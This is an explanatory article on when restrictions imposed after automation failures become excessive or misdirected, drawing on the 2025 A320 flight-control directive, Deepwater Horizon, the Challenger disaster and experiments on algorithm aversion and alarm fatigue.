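# Overcorrection after automation failures and its effect on the design of successor systems

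## What counts as overcorrection after an automation failure

When an automated system fails and hurts people, its makers or regulators often restrict it. They may ban it, hand its work back to people, fit a device that blocks certain actions, or require a new approval. Overcorrection is a restriction whose drawbacks outweigh the protection it provides, or one that limits the wrong thing. Engineers then design the next version of the system under that restriction, so a mistake made in the first week can carry over to machines that had no part in the failure.

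In practice, there is little time to judge what counts as overcorrection. After a machine hurts people, someone has to decide by the next day what it may still do.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), a research site that republishes US accident records, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people aboard. The suspected cause was a fault in the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps steer the aircraft. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls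 depend on. The same day, European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the suspect computers before the aircraft flew again, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site.

The regulators acted with limited knowledge. The US order, which the Federal Aviation Administration later published as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), describes the computer only as a "possible contributing factor". The worst case it gives is an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The agency skipped the usual public comment period. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the work. The type as a whole kept flying. On newer aircraft, the fix reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines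 scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025); some older ones needed new hardware.

Few people would call this an overcorrection. That seems right, but the reasons are not obvious, and in other cases they support the opposite conclusion.

### Terms

A *constraint* is any limit people put on a system after it fails: a ban, a manual mode, a filter, an approval step, a legal duty. The *successor system* is whatever engineers design under that constraint, whether a repaired version, the next model or a replacement. For the A320, the constraint was a ban on one version of the computer, L104, in certain aircraft configurations. The successor was the same aircraft with a different version installed.

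An *excessive* constraint acts on the mechanism that failed but does more expected harm, through cost or added risk, than it prevents. Grounding every A320 until the US investigators closed their case would probably have been excessive. The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft of the family on the US register and thought that only about 550 of them might need the work, so most of the grounded aircraft would not have had the problem. A *misdirected* constraint does not act on the mechanism that failed. Extra training for JetBlue's pilots would have been misdirected, because a computer moved the elevator. Overcorrection includes both excessive and misdirected constraints, and some constraints are both. A *proportionate* constraint acts on the mechanism and removes more expected harm than it adds.

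*Undercorrection* is a response that leaves the mechanism of failure largely in place. It can occur together with overcorrection. If the airline had retrained its pilots at great expense but kept the faulty computer, it would have spent too much and still been in danger. An argument over whether a regulator was too strict or too lax can overlook the possibility that it was both.

Public policy scholars have a similar concept, policy overreaction. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines it as a policy that imposes objective or perceived social costs without offsetting benefits, and concludes that overreaction is both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. Counting injuries and dollars emphasizes the facts, but interpretation still matters. If a strict rule persuades frightened passengers to fly again, that is a real benefit that a count of injuries will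 not include.

### Four questions

Sorting constraints into these classes comes down to four questions.

1. Does the constraint act on the mechanism that failed?
2. Does it remove more expected harm than it adds in cost and new risk?
3. Was it reasonable on what people knew at the time?
4. Does it have an exit criterion, that is, a condition, stated in advance, for lifting or loosening it?

Most of this has a precedent in European law. The precautionary principle allows authorities to act before the science is settled. In its 2000 guidelines on the principle, the European Commission asked that measures be proportionate and based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. It also asked authorities to review measures as new data arrive, and to keep them only while the data remain inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept. The official summary,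 EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, adds that authorities may, case by case, require a producer to prove the absence of danger. That provision is hard to reconcile with an exit criterion, because absence of danger is nearly impossible to prove and a producer who must prove it before a limit is lifted may wait a very long time.

The question about mechanism draws more on accident research. *What you find is not always what you fix* argues that the remedies investigators recommend depend not only on the causes they find, as they like to think, but also on other factors that go well beyond the familiar cognitive and political biases. A safety handbook chapter, *Abandoning the Fallacy of a Quick Fix*, lists the usual false remedies, which are quick and look like action: reprimanding the people involved, retraining them, writing a procedure, or adding a little more technology.

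The A320 order does well on these questions, except in its comparison of harm and cost. It removed the suspect version and left the rest of the aircraft alone. One event, a plausible mechanism and a catastrophic worst case were reasonable grounds for acting in November, whatever the investigators conclude later. Each aircraft could return to service as soon as it had a sound computer. On cost, the FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft at $85 an hour, or $140,250 for the 550 US aircraft. It had no figure for parts, and it did not count the cost of delays to passengers or give a probability for the worst case. Judging the order worthwhile therefore means assuming that the fix was cheap enough for even a small chance of losing an airliner to justify it. That is probably correct, but nobody had calculated it.

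### A worked example

In a hypothetical factory, an automated line causes 2 serious injuries a year, 1.5 of them from a single fault. The managers could switch to manual operation, which would prevent both injuries but add 3 from human error and cost $10 million a year. They could instead repair the fault, which would prevent 1.5 injuries and cost $1 million.

| Option | Injuries a year | Injuries a year if the fault can also cause a disaster | Cost |
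|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the line as it is | 2 | 7 | none |
| Manual operation | 3 | 3 | $10 million a year |
| Repair the fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1 million |

In the first column of injuries, manual operation does worse than the repair, and even worse than doing nothing. People may find that last result hard to accept the day after someone has lost a hand.

Suppose the unrepaired fault also carries a 10% chance each year of an accident that injures 50 people. That adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 expected injuries a year, bringing the automated line's total to 7, compared with 3 for manual work. Manual operation is the right choice until someone repairs the fault. It prevents 4 expected injuries a year for $10 million, or $2.5 million each. A manager who thinks that is too much to pay to prevent a serious injury would have to say so.

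The result depends heavily on that 10%. The two options have equal expected injuries when 2 + 50*p* = 3, where *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster, so they break even at *p* = 2%. At 1%, the automated line is again the safer choice. Someone deciding the morning after an accident will rarely know whether the true figure is 1% or 10%.

The diagnosis may be wrong as well. If *q* is the probability that the engineers have found the right fault, and a wrong repair changes nothing, then repairing and restarting the line leaves 0.5*q* + 7(1 − *q*) expected injuries a year. This is below 3 when *q* is above about 62%. If *q* is lower, the managers should keep the line on manual while the engineers continue looking.

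### Interim and permanent constraints

If the repair takes three months, manual operation during that time costs $2.5 million and leads to 0.75 expected injuries, compared with 1.75 on the unrepaired line. If the managers keep the line on manual after the repair, each further year costs another $10 million and leads to 2.5 more expected injuries than the repaired line would. The same constraint is therefore proportionate until the repair is finished and excessive afterward.

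It helps to separate *interim* constraints, which hold while people look for the cause or build the repair, from *permanent* ones, which become part of the rules for every successor. An interim constraint can be crude and broad because it is temporary, but a permanent one needs to be based on a diagnosis of the failure.

Aviation regulators have terms for the difference. In a directive on cracked engine cylinder heads, the FAA (2025) described the European order behind its own as an "interim action" because the search for the root cause was still going on. Some rules also name a "terminating action", which is work that ends the constraint. Under an interim rule of September 2026 that Airways (2026) described, operators of certain Airbus aircraft must repeat a visual inspection at least every 500 flights or 1,000 flight hours, whichever comes first, but can end the cycle with a more thorough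 inspection. The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that when a new directive supersedes an old one, the duties under the old one lapse.

The A320 order went through such a revision. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had accepted only one replacement, the L103+ version of the computer. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026 after a public consultation, still bans L104 but accepts any later version that Airbus approves, except the faulty ones. If the emergency wording had remained, it would have kept those aircraft on an old computer and excluded its improved successors, unless the agency granted exceptions one at a time.

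Regulators have imposed at least one interim constraint on an AI system. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, from processing Italian users' data and gave the company 20 days to report its response. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, remedied several of the violations and resumed service that spring while the investigation continued.

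Developers can also impose limits on themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists revoking access, rolling a model back to an earlier version and restricting what AI agents may do. The conditions for such steps can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized one developer for promising to pause development "when necessary" without specifying what would trigger a pause. A company that has not defined the trigger will also have trouble defining when the pause should end.

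### Why the judgement is hard

In the factory example, the yearly chance of disaster was 10%, so even if the unrepaired line had kept running, there was about a 97% chance of no disaster during the three months of manual work. The managers made the right decision, but they will almost certainly look back on a $2.5 million bill, perhaps an injury from manual work, and no disaster they can show they prevented. Sunstein (2020), in *On Neglecting Regulatory Benefits*, calls the general problem "benefit neglect". His example is a 2017 US executive order that told agencies to remove two regulations for each new one and set them a budget that counted only the costs of rules. Anyone who calls a safety rule an overcorrection after a quiet year may be making the same mistake.

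The opposite mistake is to overlook the harm a constraint does. This happens because the official who signs an order will be blamed for the next crash, while other people bear the missed connections and cancelled shifts. *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert* (Helsloot and Schmidt, 2017) argues that safety regulations are too often disproportionate in this sense, with costs that exceed their benefits, and that years of effort to reduce the burden have achieved little. Since people can overlook either the benefits or the harms of a constraint, it isn't safe to presume that a constraint is justified or that it is excessive.

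Hindsight adds to the problem, and psychologists have measured its effects in experiments. Once people know that radiation can corrupt a flight computer's data, the software update that left the computer exposed looks careless. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that people have sometimes explained accidents as fitting a theory of safety that those same accidents had proved wrong. A constraint based on such an explanation may address the cause everyone already believed in.

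### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident investigations are the best source on whether a constraint acts on the right mechanism, because investigators take the machine apart. But Cedergren and Petersen (2011) note in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* that investigators must stop at a partly arbitrary point, and that their existing assumptions about how accidents happen strongly influence which causes they emphasise.

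Before-and-after records and cost studies are the useful evidence on the balance of harm and cost, but both are hard to interpret because other things change in the same years as the constraint. Public inquiries and trials are better evidence of what was reasonable at the time, since they can bring out memos and testimony about who knew what and when. Theory can explain why a regulator might overshoot, but it can't establish that a particular one did. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single influence on how people treat a machine that has made an error, but the stakes are usually much lower than when lives are at risk.

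Popchanovska and colleagues classified 6,893 entries from three databases of AI incidents and found that 19.5% to 25.2% of entries, depending on the database, described restrictions on a system or its use in response to the incident. Each entry is based on one news article, so repairs that companies make quietly are missing. The figures also do not measure whether the restrictions worked.

Tests of AI models come closest to a controlled comparison. A tester can give a chatbot the same thousand harmless requests before and after the developer tightens its restrictions, and count how many more it refuses.

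## Theories of why responses to failure overshoot or fall short

People who see a machine fail learn something about it and should treat it differently afterwards. Several theories explain why they may change their behaviour too much or for too long, while others predict that they will change it too little. Someone who has read only about overcorrection will tend to see it where it hasn't happened. Most of these theories come from the study of organisations, finance and public policy, so applying them to automation is partly an inference.

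### The hot stove effect

People who drop an option after a bad result get no more results from it, so they never find out whether the first one was bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this as a general problem with learning from experience. They named it after the hot stove in Mark Twain's story about a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one.

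Suppose a new system yields +3 or −1 with equal odds each time a manager uses it, an average of +1, while the old system always yields 0. The manager returns to the old system as soon as the new one's observed average turns negative. Half of managers get −1 on the first try and drop the better system for good. The rest start with +3, and only about 9% of them ever quit, because it takes at least four losses to make their average negative. Overall, 54% end up with the worse system. A manager who overrates the new system keeps using it, so further results soon correct the mistake.

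A manager who commits to three tries before deciding will drop the system only after three straight losses, which happens one time in eight. But Denrell and March point out that people who learn more slowly in this way also stay longer with options that really are bad. If the system can injure people, each extra try may cause another injury.

Many constraints reduce how much people use a system without banning it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the same pessimistic bias appears in such cases. In his example, an option's results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two results average +1, ten more tries bring the expected average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, one more try raises it only to −2/3. Across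 all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% end up below zero. The bias is larger when results vary more, and it fades as the number of tries grows. Most ideal Bayesian learners also end up too pessimistic, even though their estimates are right on average.

A regulator that limits a system to a few sites also slows the collection of evidence that would justify lifting the limit. If the regulator requires a good safety record before lifting it, there must be some way to establish one, such as tests, simulations or results from places that never imposed the limit.

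Missing information is probably only part of the explanation. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment in which some participants saw the results of both the option they chose and the one they didn't. They picked the better option 52% of the time in the condition where an option improved and 64% of the time where one got worse. For participants who saw only the results of their own choices, the figures were 44% and 67%. Seeing both results roughly halved the gap, but people remained slower to respond to improvement than to decline. Psychologists study whether people are even harsher towards machines under the name algorithm aversion.

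### Where to set a safeguard

A safeguard that blocks suspicious cases needs a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *C* the loss from blocking a harmless case and *H* the loss from allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C* and allowing has an expected loss of *pH*, so blocking is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If *H* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. If people decide after an accident that *H* is 999 times *C*, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the safeguard begins to block every case with a risk between 0.1% and 1%. This change is correct learning if they had underestimated the harm, but overcorrection if the accident only made a familiar harm more vivid.

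It can be hard to tell which has happened, and that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. Officials who consider the two values of *H* equally likely should use their average, 549 times *C*, which puts the threshold at about 0.18%, much closer to the strict setting than to the lenient one. A strict response to an ambiguous accident can therefore be reasonable even if the harm turns out to have been no worse than people thought.

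When harmful cases are rare, a stricter filter can block many harmless cases for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests to an online service is harmful. After an incident, the company tightens its filter so that it catches 99% of harmful requests instead of 90%, but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones instead of 1%. Out of a million requests, the tighter filter would catch 9 more harmful ones and block about 40,000 more harmless ones.

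| Filter | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost if *H* = 99*C* | Total cost if *H* = 999*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9,900*C* | 99,900*C* |
| Original | 90 | 9,999 | 10,989*C* | 19,989*C* |
| Stricter | 99 | 49,995 | 50,094*C* | 50,994*C* |

The stricter filter catches 9 more harmful requests than the original and blocks 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 4,400 for each extra catch. It is worth having only if *H* is more than about 4,400 times *C*, which may be true of a request for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If *H* is 999 times *C*, the original filter is easily justified but the stricter one is not. A company could miss this by looking at the average, because the stricter filter blocks about 505 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. That is well below 999, but the original filter would have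 caught most of those harmful requests anyway.

### Fear and blame

A single accident can change what a whole society believes about a risk. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a striking event, some people say the danger is serious. Others who know little about it reasonably treat these statements as information and repeat them (an informational cascade). Still others have doubts but go along to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Each new statement makes the danger easier to recall, and so more plausible to the next person. Activists, companies and officials who understand the process can set it off on purpose.

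Kuran and Sunstein count the reaction to the 1996 explosion of the airliner TWA Flight 800 off New York among the costly errors of this kind. They also say that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to long-ignored problems. Cascades do not always lead to stricter rules. In another of their examples, corporations publicise huge damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. A company could publicise an absurd safety rule in the same way.

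Probability neglect is a related error. People feeling a strong emotion may respond to how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. This differs from the availability heuristic, which raises their estimate of the probability. If people are neglecting probability, showing them that the risk is a hundred times smaller than they feared will do little to change the constraint they want.

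Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, describes a feeling in hindsight after crises that decision-makers should have known about the problem and fixed it in advance, and notes that this feeling tends to come with an impulse towards large reforms. The pressure for reform may be greatest where accidents are rare. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, suggests that a safer society may find an accident more scandalous, and lists an identifiable victim and villain among the features that can provoke an outcry.

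Officials face more blame for approving a harmful machine than for blocking a useful one, because the victims of an approved machine can be identified, unlike the people a blocked machine would have saved. This lowers the official's threshold. Suppose *H* is 99 times *C*, but the official feels only a tenth of the cost of a wrongly blocked case. The official's threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 99), or about 0.1% instead of 1%, the same as if the harm were ten times worse. Such an official can judge the risk accurately and still be about ten times too strict.

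### Why constraints last

In social science, path dependence means that an early choice makes later alternatives harder to reach. A safety rule can have this effect. Rule-makers add it while everyone is paying attention, but removing it later requires a second decision from an official who will be blamed if an accident follows, at a time when few people care. Firms that have already paid to comply may prefer that new competitors pay too, and engineers may have designed the successor system around the rule. International rules are even harder to revise because many countries have to agree.

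In a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Giannetti (2026) gives a similar account as one possible reason financial regulation is complex. After a crisis, politicians and regulators want to be seen acting decisively and may add poorly designed rules on top of the old ones. Giannetti also discusses researchers who think the rules can be too complicated without being too strict, and that the largest banks should, if anything, hold somewhat more capital. Some regulators try to limit the accumulation of rules by imposing new safety requirements only when the benefits justify the cost.

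The aftermath of the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that some constraints last much longer than others. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest oil spill in US history. The Interior Department suspended new deep-water drilling for six months while a commission investigated. Carrigan recounts in *Reform in Real Time* that a federal court found the order too broad, and the department replaced it with another that had much the same effect. The department lifted the suspension about six weeks early but attached new requirements, so the first deep-water permit came only at the end of February 2011. The interim drilling safety rule became final in 2012, largely unchanged and covering more operations. But the department's cautious plan for leasing new areas, announced in December 2010, was replaced within about 18 months by a programme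 that opened most of the known offshore resources.

The rule survived and the leasing plan did not, roughly as path dependence would predict, since a formal rule takes more work to undo. But a constraint may last simply because it is a good one, and this rule required independent checks of well design and more testing of blowout preventers, the equipment meant to stop a well from gushing.

### Risks that a constraint adds

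In the factory example, manual operation prevented two injuries a year and caused three. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called this kind of exchange a risk–risk trade-off. Weighing it requires estimating what people will do once the constraint is in place, such as how many passengers will drive if a regulator grounds an aircraft.

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues against the strongest version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Inaction and strict regulation create risks too, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids every option. This is a good argument against the strong version but a weaker one against the European guidelines, which already call for authorities to compare acting with not acting. The OECD's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* likewise calls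 for regulators to account for trade-offs between risks, and acknowledges that removing every risk may not be in citizens' interest.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. In his view, a new safety device adds another part that can fail, give a misleading signal or interact with other devices in ways its designers did not foresee. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had added modifications on top of modifications. When a relief valve meant to protect the system from excess pressure stuck open in 1979, operators faced contradictory readings and could not work out what the reactor was doing.

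The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model supports a more hopeful view of extra safeguards. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the model treats each defence as a slice with holes, so that an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Two independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss 1%. If both miss the same cases, they will still miss 10%, and if the second confuses the operators, the result may be worse than with one alone. Perrow's argument is a good reason to test how a new safeguard interacts with the old ones, but it gives no way to determine how many safeguards are too many, and taken alone it would count against useful ones as well.

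### Why responses may fall short

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rockets' O-ring seals would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen erosion in the O-rings on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster until the violation becomes normal practice.

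Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms behind it. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution. Past success gives false reassurance. Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them. Outside overseers gradually become too close to those they oversee. None of this requires anyone to be reckless, and the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

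The absence of disaster is more accurately called weak evidence of safety than, as Barkett and colleagues have it, a logically invalid basis for inferring it. The space shuttle programme completed 24 flights without losing a shuttle before *Challenger*'s loss on the 25th. A flaw that destroyed one flight in 50 would still have allowed 24 safe flights in a row about 62% of the time.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that people who learn about risks from experience generally act as if rare events were rarer than they are. The hot stove effect is an exception, in which a very bad result makes people avoid the option that produced it. The timing of a failure may therefore matter a great deal. People may permanently abandon a technology that has a disaster in its first year, but make only a minor repair if the same disaster comes after twenty quiet years.

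The evidence for normalisation comes largely from disasters, which makes it hard to judge how common it is. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate together in the companies building the most advanced AI. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But they accept that their three historical cases show how the drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Estimating that would require records from organisations that drifted without an accident, or that noticed the drift and stopped it.

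Industry influence can have the same effect. Companies have more at stake in a rule than any one member of the public, and they often employ most of the experts. If an official feels all the losses from blocking but only a tenth of the harm from not blocking, the threshold for *p* rises from 1% to about 9%. After the Gulf spill, pressure from the oil industry and the affected states helped end the drilling suspension early.

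But the industry was not alone in wanting more oil. Carrigan counted 22 congressional hearings that substantially discussed offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, and only one between 1996 and 2009. Polls had also shifted towards support for energy production. A regulator that seems to have given in to industry may also be doing what voters and legislators want.

Public attention also fades quickly. In March 2010, the month before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas. They published more than 200 in May, but by August coverage was approaching its old level. Hearings on regulation fell from 13 in 2010 to 3 in 2012. In March 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who did the opposite by 15 percentage points. A year later, the gap was 18 points.

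The most dramatic reform of that period, the breakup of the Minerals Management Service, changed little. The agency had leased offshore areas, regulated drilling on them and collected the revenue. Two of its successors kept the same New Orleans offices and computer system, and a senior official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Carrigan suggests this may have a benefit, since a symbolic reform can satisfy a brief demand for action without locking in a policy that people will soon regret. That defence holds only if the public's calmer opinion is the better one. If its alarm in May 2010 was justified, the symbolic reform let that alarm fade without much change.

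Harm that occurs in small amounts may never get much attention. Around 1966, US road crashes killed about 50,000 people a year, mostly a few at a time. According to Lupo, safety policy until then had concentrated on preventing collisions, through better roads, reliable brakes, driver education and traffic rules. For decades, this approach left in place much of what killed people in crashes. The focus shifted only from the late 1960s to features such as seat belts and airbags, which protect people when a crash happens.

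### Comparisons across crises

*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Responses in its ten case studies ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to stronger incentives, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. The cases do not support a general rule that governments overreact. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note that some crises, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina, produced no significant regulatory change, and that some major rules came without a crisis. They chose cases in which some change typically did follow, because they wanted to know how it happened. The volume therefore cannot show how often a crisis leads to new rules or how often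 those rules are excessive.

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a talk from the same project, helps explain why responses differ. It associates significant reform with severe harm, clear victims and villains, repeated events and a sense that the same thing could happen here. Another factor is whether the government had already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked, in which case a reform that looks like a hasty reaction can be years overdue. For example, regulators and the oil industry had discussed safety management systems since the early 1990s, and preliminary work on a rule had begun in 2006, but such systems became mandatory only after the Gulf spill.

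The same accident can also lead to different outcomes in neighbouring industries. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared US banking with asset management in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. He attributes differences in how strict the new rules were to the way regulators' ideas about their role interacted with their concerns about reputation. This fits the argument about blame, though the pressure evidently varies between regulators.

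Balleisen adds that the process often takes a decade or more because diagnosing a crisis and writing rules are both complicated. The people who impose an emergency limit in the first week act when fear and blame are strongest. Industry influence and fading attention have more time to affect those who write the permanent rule years later, so one failure could produce an interim limit that is too broad and a permanent one that is too weak. *Policy Shock* favours standing expert bodies that investigate crises and recommend policy. Balleisen gives the US National Transportation Safety Board and the Dutch Safety Board as models, and says such bodies should have independence, legal powers to investigate and a way to check what happens to their recommendations.

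## Experiments on how people treat a machine after it errs

People who see a machine make mistakes often switch to a human, even when the human makes bigger mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and used details from real business-school students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students.

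Those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even though it was the better forecaster. The result held in a second task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. *Reproducing the original findings*, a set of course notes that reanalyzes the original data, reports that in the largest experiment, 302 of the 528 participants who had not seen the model perform (57%) chose it, compared with 217 of the 508 who had (43%). Seeing their own errors made no significant difference to what people chose. On average, they would have earned 49 cents by choosing the model and 30 cents by choosing their own forecast.

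Some of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen neither forecaster at work expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. Those who had watched the model guessed about 15, which was closer, and still expected it to do better than they would. The overcorrection was in rejecting the model for a worse forecaster. Even among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, watching it perform lowered the share who chose it from 63% to 55%.

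The hot stove effect can't explain this, because many participants had a full set of results for both forecasters. But everyone who saw the model work also saw it err, so the experiments can't separate the effect of its errors from the effect of seeing it at all. The errors were also routine misses, much less serious than a crash or an injury.

### A small amount of control

The same researchers then looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal publication 2018), they told participants that a model for forecasting students' test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants chose between their own forecasts and the model's, and some could alter the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

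| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

People wanted some control over the forecasts but cared little about how much they had. The groups that could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

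This suggests that the designer of a successor system could give operators a limited override, as an option between restarting the old machine unchanged and going back to manual work. The override would keep most of the machine's accuracy and make operators willing to use it. The limit is useful because people's adjustments to a good forecast often make it worse.

A cautious engineer could reasonably object to applying this idea to dangerous machines without changes. A pilot whose autopilot starts a dive must be able to disconnect it, and a 2% correction would be useless. A token override might also lead people to accept a bad machine as easily as a good one. The experiments could not detect that, because their model was always better than the people using it.

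Other studies suggest that people dislike giving up authority, whether to a person or a machine. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes research in which participants underused both human and AI agents that demonstrably outperformed them. Evidence of good performance increased their reliance on AI but rarely removed the wish for control. Whether keeping control improves decisions seems to depend on what the person knows. In one lending study, people improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they had plenty of information and could question its advice. In a study of teacher hiring in Ghana, evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations, and full automation did better than evaluators assisted by the AI.

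### When people follow machines too readily

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports an apparently opposite result. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, but participants who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The preference for algorithms was weaker when participants had to choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own.

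These findings can be reconciled, because people seem fairly willing to trust an algorithm until they see its errors. Logg and colleagues' participants did not learn how accurate the advice was, and in the airline task, too, most people chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform.

An experiment with a rescue robot is harder to fit into this account. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. Minutes later, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot's directions, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

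Half of these people had seen the robot fail, so hidden errors can't explain their behaviour, but the apparent danger and lack of time may. Irlenbusch describes a forecasting experiment in which time pressure made people less confident in their own judgement and more willing to use an algorithm. The alternative was also less obvious here. In the forecasting studies, the experimenter explicitly asked people to choose between the model and their own judgement, while in the corridor the robot gave directions and nobody offered other advice.

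This account is plausible, but the studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered. The staged fire also involved only twenty-six people, some of whom may have guessed that they were safe. If the account is right, the same person might follow a faulty machine during an emergency and later reject a good one after a week to think about it.

### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

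Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named both errors in *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Misuse* is relying on automation when one shouldn't, as the people in the corridor did, and *disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, as many of the forecasters did. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

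Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. About 9% of its alarms will be real. After it misses a dangerous case, the manufacturer makes it more sensitive, and it now sounds in 99.9% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. Only about 2% of its alarms are then real. Operators who used to respond to 90% of alarms must still respond to more than about 89.2% for the change to improve safety, so even a slight loss of patience with false alarms would cancel the benefit.

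In laboratory experiments, people respond less often to alarms that are often false. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and about nine in ten students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. Operators sometimes go further and silence a warning. In January 1987, Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal in Maryland and into the path of an Amtrak train, killing 16 people. Investigators found that someone had muffled the warning whistle in the cab with tape.

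Experienced operators may cope better with false alarms than students do. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at US air traffic control centres, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They could see the aircraft's tracks and judge the danger for themselves, while Bliss's students had much less information. Designers may therefore be able to accept more false alarms when operators can check them. Suppressing false alarms in software, as Uber did in its self-driving cars, risks suppressing real ones too.

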